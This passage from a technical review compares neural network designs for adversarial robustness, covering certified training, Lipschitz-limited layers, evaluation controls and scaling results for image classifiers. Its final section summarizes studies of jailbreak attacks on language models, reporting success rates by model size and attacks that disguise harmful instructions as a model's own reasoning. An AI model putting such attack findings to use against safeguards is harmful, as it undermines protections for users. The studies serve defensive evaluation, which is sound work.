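$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}}.$$

With 500 hidden units, this gives a tightness of 0.056. Adding depth loosens the bounds much faster than adding width. Making the layer four times as wide halves the tightness, but doubling the number of layers to four can square it, reducing it to about 0.003 or less.

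Certified training, which lowers an upper bound on the worst loss within the budget, can make up for some of this. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with interval bounds on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network raised this accuracy further, but by less each time.

Doubling the width brought only small gains on test images. Of the methods in the table, SABR computes intervals only for a small region around an attacked image, and IBP-R uses interval bounds only as an extra penalty.

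| Training and budget | Clean, standard width (%) | Clean, double width (%) | Certified, standard width (%) | Certified, double width (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, 2/255 | 67.93 | 68.06 | 55.85 | 56.18 |
| IBP-R, 2/255 | 78.43 | 80.46 | 60.87 | 62.03 |
| SABR, 2/255 | 79.24 | 79.89 | 62.84 | 63.28 |
| Interval bounds, 8/255 | 47.35 | 47.83 | 34.17 | 33.98 |
| SABR, 8/255 | 50.78 | 51.56 | 34.12 | 34.95 |

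Certified accuracy rose with width in four of the five settings and fell slightly with interval training at 8/255, although Mao and colleagues write that it improved in all five. Only one of the gains exceeds one percentage point, and doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights in most layers.

An engineer who wants proofs from interval bounds should start from a wide network of moderate depth. This advice conflicts with the rules for adversarially trained residual networks, which Huang, Lu et al. and Peng et al. both made more robust by making them deeper and narrower.

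Training for maximum tightness restricts the network too much. On a smaller network with perturbations of up to 2/255, interval training reached a tightness of 0.80 and a certified accuracy of 51.3%. SABR reached a tightness of only 0.18, but its certified accuracy was 57.7% and its clean accuracy was almost 13 points higher.

### Layers with a built-in Lipschitz limit

A designer can also limit how much each layer amplifies a perturbation. If no layer can increase a perturbation's Euclidean norm, neither can the whole network. A perturbation of norm $\varepsilon$ then moves the list of class scores by at most $\varepsilon$ and shrinks the gap between any two scores by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$. If the top score leads by 0.3, the label is therefore guaranteed against perturbations of norm up to $0.3/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.21. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*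 that this certificate takes a single forward pass, so no image is left undecided because time ran out.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants usually gives a loose bound, but it can be tight for orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. LiResNet, which Hu and others introduced in 2023, instead limits its Lipschitz constant by estimating each block's constant during training and penalising their product. BRONet (2025) builds convolutions that meet the limit exactly, but their arithmetic is slower.

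Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) dropped convolutions in *LipNeXt*. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero entry of 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. It replaces ReLU with an activation that takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged, so negative values keep their magnitude.

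The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three Euclidean budgets. AOL is an earlier design with nearly orthogonal layers.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean (%) | 36/255 (%) | 72/255 (%) | 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
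| LipNeXt, large | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

The small LipNeXt and BRONet have similar sizes and clean accuracies, and LipNeXt leads by 0.6 to 3.4 points. However, the best network depends on the perturbation budget. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy but leads at 108/255.

Depth matters less here than with interval bounds, because if each layer has a Lipschitz bound of one, the product of those bounds is one at any depth. Hu and colleagues compared networks with a billion weights and 8 to 128 layers on 400 ImageNet classes. Certified accuracy stayed between 28.6% and 30.0% and was highest at 32 layers.

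These Euclidean budgets are small. A perturbation of length 36/255 changes each value by about 0.65/255 when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. Scores at these budgets can't be compared with certified accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 or 8/255.

### The best certified accuracies and their price

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports the strongest certified training results for ReLU networks under $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The loss combines interval bounds with scores on attacked images, and an extra term pulls the network's internal features towards those of an adversarially trained teacher. Both networks use CNN-7, the standard seven-layer design, so comparing them also shows how much clean accuracy is lost by training for provable robustness.

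| Data and budget | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) | Teacher, clean (%) | Teacher, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 | 88.23 | 73.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 | 78.16 | 41.62 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86 | 32.30 | 27.61 | 47.18 | 34.17 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 | 40.30 | 25.34 |

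Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by about 7 points at a perturbation size of 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255. De Palma notes that Lipschitz-limited networks do better at 8/255 and suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at that size.

On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt with 512 million weights, trained on extra generated images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 36/255. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion weights certified 41.2% at the same budget. Its clean accuracy was 57.0%, about 19 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50. BRONet certified 40.7% on ImageNet with only 86 million weights, but it trained on generated images and the ImageNet LipNeXt did not.

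Small differences between these records may come from tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned several methods on CNN-7 and compared the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Retuning alone improved SABR by more than a percentage point on both measures at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, methods from different years gave similar results, and the oldest was still among the best for high clean accuracy. The researchers tuned on the test images, as is common in the field. When they tuned on separate validation images, every method's trade-offs worsened, so published figures are probably too high.

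Kaulen and colleagues kept the computation manageable by first scoring candidates with fast bounds that need no case splitting, then running the full verifier only on the finalists. Cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change the final comparison on CIFAR-10, and it reduced total verification time for SABR at 2/255 from 1,585 hours to 227.

### Robustness distributions

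Certified accuracy describes a network at one perturbation budget. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues instead find the critical $\varepsilon$ of each correctly labelled image, the largest budget at which its label is provably safe. These values form the network's robustness distribution. The surviving share at a given budget is the fraction of these values at or above it.

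They search for each value by repeatedly narrowing a range. If the verifier proves an image safe at 0.05, the image is also safe at 0.03, and a counterexample at 0.03 also rules out safety at 0.05. With 200 possible budgets, eight answers would be enough, but undecided queries raised the average to about 12.7. Running two queries at a time reduced the average to 11.8.

Comparing two designs at a single perturbation budget can be misleading. At 0.012, a budget common in earlier work, one digit classifier kept 100% of its correct labels and another kept 93%. At 0.04, the first kept 49% and the second 66%. Each network was tested on at most 100 images, so the 17-point gap at 0.04 has a standard error of about seven points if the samples are treated as independent. The reversal is therefore likely, but the exact gap is uncertain.

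The distributions also show whether networks fail on the same images. Across 12 digit classifiers with standard training, the rank correlation between two networks' critical values averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. An image that is fragile for one design may therefore be fairly safe for another, and comparing the designs' accuracies would not reveal this.

For larger networks, the method again leaves some cases undecided. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier could not resolve any query for 30% of images after standard training and 62% after PGD training. For a PGD-trained convolutional network, the average gap between the largest budget proved safe and the smallest with a counterexample was 0.046 (nearly 12/255), which is larger than the usual budget. Dropping the unsolved images would bias the results toward images that are easy to verify. An engineer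 should plot both limits for each design and rank two designs only at budgets where their ranges don't overlap.

A Lipschitz-limited network gives a lower limit on each image's critical value in one forward pass, so finding the distribution of these limits takes almost no extra computation. The true critical values may be larger.

### Whether designs that verify well also resist attacks

A network's accuracy under attack is at least as high as its certified accuracy. But the networks that score best under attack are often nearly impossible to verify. De Palma's teacher for perturbations of 2/255 scored 73.26% under AutoAttack, yet the verifier certified only 1.2% of the 500 images it checked, with a limit of ten minutes per image. The student scored 70.71% under AutoAttack and had a certified accuracy of 64.4%. At 8/255, the teacher scored 41.62% under AutoAttack with no images certified,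 and the student scored 36.80% with 35.8% certified.

The teacher and student share an architecture, so this difference comes from training. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues provide some evidence about architecture. They trained a small and a large network with the stability penalty in five settings. The large network was more accurate under PGD in all five but had lower certified accuracy in four. On digits at a budget of 0.3, the large network scored 93.25% under PGD and the small one 92.05%, but their certified accuracies were 59.60% and 80.68%. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the large network was trained with looser interval bounds and the verifier checked it on only the first 1,000 images.

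An engineer who needs guarantees should therefore use fast certified bounds to compare designs during development, since ranking them by PGD may favour networks that the verifier can't certify. If resistance to known attacks is enough, choosing by certified accuracy sacrifices a lot of accuracy under attack. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified network scores 36.40% under AutoAttack, while several of the adversarially trained residual networks described earlier score above 50%.

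## Checking that the architecture caused the gain

A redesigned network often differs from the old one in more than its architecture. Its designers may also have trained it differently, made it larger or tuned it for longer, and any of these can raise robust accuracy by more than a typical redesign does. Someone deciding whether to accept a claimed gain can check six things, in this order:

1. Both designs had the same training, and the engineers also tuned each one separately.
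2. The designs match in number of weights and in computation.
3. Each score averages several runs with different random seeds.
4. The final attack is stronger than the one that guided the design.
5. The final test images played no part in the design or the tuning.
6. The new design beats one picked at random from the same candidates, and one picked by clean accuracy.

### Separating architecture from training

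Suppose a new design scores 54.5%, an old one scored 48.0%, and a paper credits all 6.5 points to the architecture. But the new design also used a newer training recipe. To separate the two causes, an engineer trains each design with each recipe. The scores below are invented.

| | Old training (%) | New training (%) | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 48.0 | 54.0 | 6.0 |
| New design | 49.0 | 54.5 | 5.5 |
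| Gain from architecture | 1.0 | 0.5 | |

The architecture adds 1.0 point with the old training and 0.5 with the new, so on average it accounts for 0.75 of the 6.5-point gain. The 0.5-point figure is the relevant one for anyone who plans to use the new training.

If each score is the mean of three runs and the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points, the average architecture effect of 0.75 points has a standard error of 0.17, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 0.5-point gain with the new training is less certain because it is only about two standard errors from zero. The difference between the 1.0-point and 0.5-point gains has a standard error of 0.35, so we can't tell from these runs whether better training shrinks the benefit of the redesign.

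A shared training recipe can still favour one design, because the best value of a setting such as weight decay may differ between architectures. So the engineer should also tune each design separately, trying the same number of settings for both, and compare the best versions. If the new design does better only when trained with the recipe developed for it, the evidence supports the combination of architecture and recipe, not the architecture alone.

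Published gains often shrink under this kind of comparison. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, stabilised training alone accounted for 4.35 points of GRAPE's 5.24-point gain. Valentim and colleagues tried to isolate the architecture's effect by leaving adversarial training out of their search, but their design fell behind the architecture it started from once both were adversarially trained.

### Matching size and repeating runs

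Two networks with equal numbers of weights can need very different amounts of computation per image, as WRN-34-R and WRN-34-12 do. Total training computation matters too, because a smaller network can train on more images for the same total. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used this to beat the previous CIFAR-10 record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million weights. Their WRN-82-8 had 79 million weights and used the same training computation, but it scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the WRN-70-16. They chose a smaller network so that they could train it on more data, so the sizes and scores alone don't show that the new shape caused the gain.

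A fair comparison includes the number of weights, the computation per image and the total training computation. If a design is better on one of these measures and worse on another, the engineer has to decide which measure limits the intended use.

Training with several seeds matters most when the claimed gain is small. If the full-size networks take too much computation to train repeatedly, the engineer can train smaller versions of both designs several times to get a rough idea of how much the results vary between seeds.

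### Gains that disappeared under a stronger attack

Researchers made three of the networks on the RobustBench leaderboard by adding a component to an adversarially trained network that was already listed. One such component, MeanSparse, removes small variations of the internal features around their mean. Another, a neural ODE block, computes its output by solving a differential equation.

| Added component and base network | Base network (%) | With component, AutoAttack (%) | With component, strongest attack (%) |
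|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, redesigned WRN-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block, WRN-70-16 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

The components appear to add between 1.0 and 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but all three networks score below the networks they came from under the strongest known attack. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack replaced the new operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For the neural ODE block, also testing on adversarial images made against the base network was enough to show the drop. An engineer can run this second test on any added component with very little work.

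Later papers don't always use these corrections. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls the larger MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10 because of its 75.28% robust accuracy, although RobustBench ranks it second, behind its base network.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) includes this check in its evaluation of a new final layer. The layer classifies an image by its distance from typical features of each class, and uses the original classifier's prediction to help compute those features. Because that prediction can switch abruptly, gradients through the new layer are unreliable. Wang therefore also attacked substitute networks, including the original classifier, and tested the resulting images on the modified network. Wang reports that the layer still made several leading networks more robust. The method includes some fine-tuning, so a complete comparison would give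 the unmodified networks the same fine-tuning.

Even when a gain survives, its size depends on the attack. Gonçalves and colleagues highlight a gain of 4.99 points for the A3 module on a PGD-trained ResNet-18, measured under their own ensemble of attacks. Under AutoAttack, the gain was 3.00 points.

### Unused test images and simple baselines

To avoid selection bias, engineers should choose designs and settings on separate validation images and use the test images only once, at the end. Even then, the bias is hard to avoid on CIFAR-10, because researchers have published results on the same 10,000 test images for years, and new designs build on those that did well. Testing on a data set that played no part in the design is a useful extra check. For example, the DSRNA designs led under PGD on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

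Designers can also tailor a network to one attack. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues invite other researchers to submit new attacks so that defences do not become adapted to AutoAttack. They accept a network without a proof of robustness only if it has usable gradients, always gives the same output for the same image and solves no optimisation problem while classifying it. Networks that break these rules are often harder to attack using gradients without being much more robust.

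The last control is for designs found by a search, which need two baselines. Random designs from the same search space show how much of the result came from the space. This baseline needs the same budget as the search, so if the search trained 150 candidates, the baseline should be the best of 150 random ones. A design chosen by clean accuracy shows how much the robustness test added. In NAS-RobBench-201, local search guided by PGD beat random search by 1.0 point, but it beat local search guided by clean accuracy by only 0.3.

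### Architecture beside training, data and size

RobustBench includes enough related networks to compare the effect of architecture with the effects of other factors. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or the lowest known accuracy where another attack reduced it slightly further.

| What changed | Comparison | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | WRN-70-16 and its redesign by Peng and colleagues, both with 50 million generated images | 70.69 | 71.07 | 0.38 |
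| Size | WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16, both with 100 million generated images | 63.38 | 66.10 | 2.72 |
| Extra images | WRN-70-16 without and with additional data | 57.14 | 65.87 | 8.73 |
| Training recipe | WRN-34-10 without extra data, from Mądry and colleagues and from a 2022 paper | 44.04 | 58.04 | 14.00 |

The table exaggerates the contrast between training and architecture. The training comparison starts with an early recipe and ends with one of the best, while the redesign started from a network that was already the strongest of its time. With ordinary PGD training, Peng and colleagues' redesign of the smaller WRN-28-10 gained 3.5 points, which is still less than half the gain from extra images. A simple change in training can also match many redesigns. For example, averaging the weights during training raised WRN-34-R, the network with the narrowed last stage, from 61.56% to 62.54%.

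Making a network larger also brings smaller gains after a point. In a series trained with one million generated images, WRN-28-10 scored 60.73%, WRN-70-16 scored 64.20% and the deeper WRN-106-16 scored 64.58%.

The CIFAR-10 leader is an ordinary wide residual network, the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, which was trained on 300 million generated images. Its accuracy is 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The best network with redesigned depths and widths, the one in the table, ranks fourth. The standings may change slowly, since the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel counted in 2026 all dated from 2018 to 2024.

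Bunzel's main results show that architecture can also distort estimates of how much robustness reduces clean accuracy. On average, these 98 networks had clean accuracy 12.0 points below the best classifier with standard training, but only 7.6 points below classifiers with standard training and the same or a similar architecture. More than a third of the apparent loss therefore came from comparing different architectures. About half of the matches across Bunzel's four sets of networks were only approximate, but the gap was almost the same, 7.9 points, for the CIFAR-10 networks with exact matches.

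### The ImageNet standings

On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the top two models are both Swin-L transformers. One, trained with a method called MIMIR, scores 59.68%, and the other, from a 2023 comparison of many architectures, scores 59.56%. The evaluation uses 5,000 images, so the difference is six images.

The 2023 comparison also includes ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and gives both architectures in two sizes:

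| | Base (%) | Large (%) | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 55.82 | 58.48 | 2.66 |
| Swin | 56.16 | 59.56 | 3.40 |
| Gain from Swin | 0.34 | 1.08 | |

Swin leads at both sizes, but its lead is smaller than the gain either architecture gets from being larger. If two of these networks disagree on a tenth of the images, the standard error of the difference in their scores is 0.45 points. Swin's lead is then 2.4 standard errors at the large size and less than one at the base size.

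Training makes a much larger difference. The leaderboard has four versions of Swin-B from different papers, with scores of 38.30%, 51.56%, 55.90% and 56.16%. Someone who used the lowest score as the baseline could credit a new architecture with a gain of almost 18 points that better training would also have produced.

Comparing entries from different papers can even reverse the apparent effect of a component. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that replacing a patch-based stem with a convolutional one made a significant difference to robustness, as did the training scheme. Their base-sized ConvNeXt with the new stem scores 56.14%, while the ordinary ConvNeXt in the 2023 comparison scores 55.82%. At the large size, theirs scores 57.70% and the ordinary one 58.48%. Because the training also differed, these scores can't establish that the stem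 helps at one size and harms at the other. Isolating its effect requires comparisons with the same training, like those Singh and colleagues ran.

### How robustness grows with size and data

Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted the test loss $L$, which combines performance on clean and attacked images, with

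$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the generated images are. Because the terms add up, enlarging the network without adding data eventually stops helping. With good images, the best way to use 100 times more computation is to have about 9 times as many weights and 11 times as many images.

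The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Reaching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the current leader needed.

Part of the remaining error may come from the test. Bartoldson and colleagues had three of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that the leading network got wrong. Based on the answers, they judged that 727 of these images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Excluding those 727 raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. If the three researchers had also correctly labelled the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.5%. The study was small and its human participants knew the research, so the exact limit on accuracy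 is uncertain.

The scaling study provides little evidence about redesigning networks. One formula, based only on the number of weights, fitted eight networks with 28 to 82 layers and widening factors from 4 to 16, which suggests that shape mattered little among them. But all eight spread their blocks evenly and used a single widening factor throughout, so the study did not test the smaller last stage that earlier studies recommend. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves call for better architectures and more efficient training, because scaling alone would take too much computation.

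Scaling results can also express an architectural gain as the extra training computation needed to match it. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) fitted a line to published results for wide residual networks. In their fit, ten times more training computation adds about 4.2 points under AutoAttack. At that rate, matching the 0.38 points from Peng and colleagues' redesign would take about 23% more computation, and gaining a full point would take about 73% more.

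Robustness rises more clearly with size on less demanding tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that, across a wide range of vision models, the attack success rate was about 13 percentage points lower on average for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. The attacks were random perturbations, masks and altered images, not small gradient-guided perturbations. The larger models were also trained differently, so the trend can't be attributed to size alone.

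### A result since the scaling study

Stalder and colleagues also propose changing the network's input by adding random noise to each image and then repeatedly applying a bilateral filter, which smooths the image but keeps its edges. They tested the networks with both standard AutoAttack and a version that handles randomness by averaging over the noise.

| Network | Without noise and filter (%) | With both, AutoAttack (%) | With both, randomness-aware AutoAttack (%) |
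|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 10 filter passes in training and 50 in testing | 61.60 | 68.56 | 63.68 |
| WRN-28-10, 20 passes in training and 80 in testing | 61.60 | 69.60 | 67.2 |
| WRN-82-12, 20 passes in training and 100 in testing | 71.41 | 74.32 | 73.00 |

The largest network would rank above the 73.71% leader under ordinary AutoAttack, but it ranks below that leader under the more suitable attack. The same change of attack reduces the first WRN-28-10's gain from seven points to two.

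The remaining gain of 1.6 points for the WRN-82-12 is promising, especially since that network trained on 50 million generated images, while the comparison network from Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 150 million. However, the WRN-82-12's clean accuracy is 2.9 points lower, and its training took too much computation to repeat. Stalder and colleagues also suspect that the filter masks some gradients, although the gain did not disappear when they used an attack designed to avoid this. RobustBench's rules exclude networks with random outputs, so this result can't be compared directly with its standings.

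### Whether larger language models resist attacks better

The evidence on language models is mixed. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models, and jailbreaks tended to succeed less often on the larger ones. The rank correlation between size and success was −0.64, but with so few models it was not statistically significant. Models of similar size also differed widely. The attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on a Mistral model with seven billion weights and 18.4% of the time on a Llama model with eight billion.

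Other studies found that larger models were no more resistant to attack, or were less resistant. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no overall correlation between size and attack success (0.11) across a set of small language models. Larger models were more vulnerable to two attacks that use meaningful text, perhaps because they understand and follow instructions better. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that a gradient-guided attack succeeded 33% of the time on a model with 1.5 billion weights and 55% on one with 32 billion. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), the smallest model in each family best resisted harmful instructions disguised as its own reasoning.

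Training may partly explain these differences. In the study of small models, those trained on more text generally resisted simple attacks better. That study also cites controlled experiments in which changing the share of safety-related training data changed how well the same model resisted jailbreaks. The GPT models lost less robustness as size increased, which the GPT and DeepSeek study attributes to safety training.

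None of these four studies isolates the effect of architecture, because the models they compare also differ in size, training data or safety training. Isolating it would require training two models of the same size but different architectures on the same text, giving both the same safety training, and testing each with attacks adapted to it.
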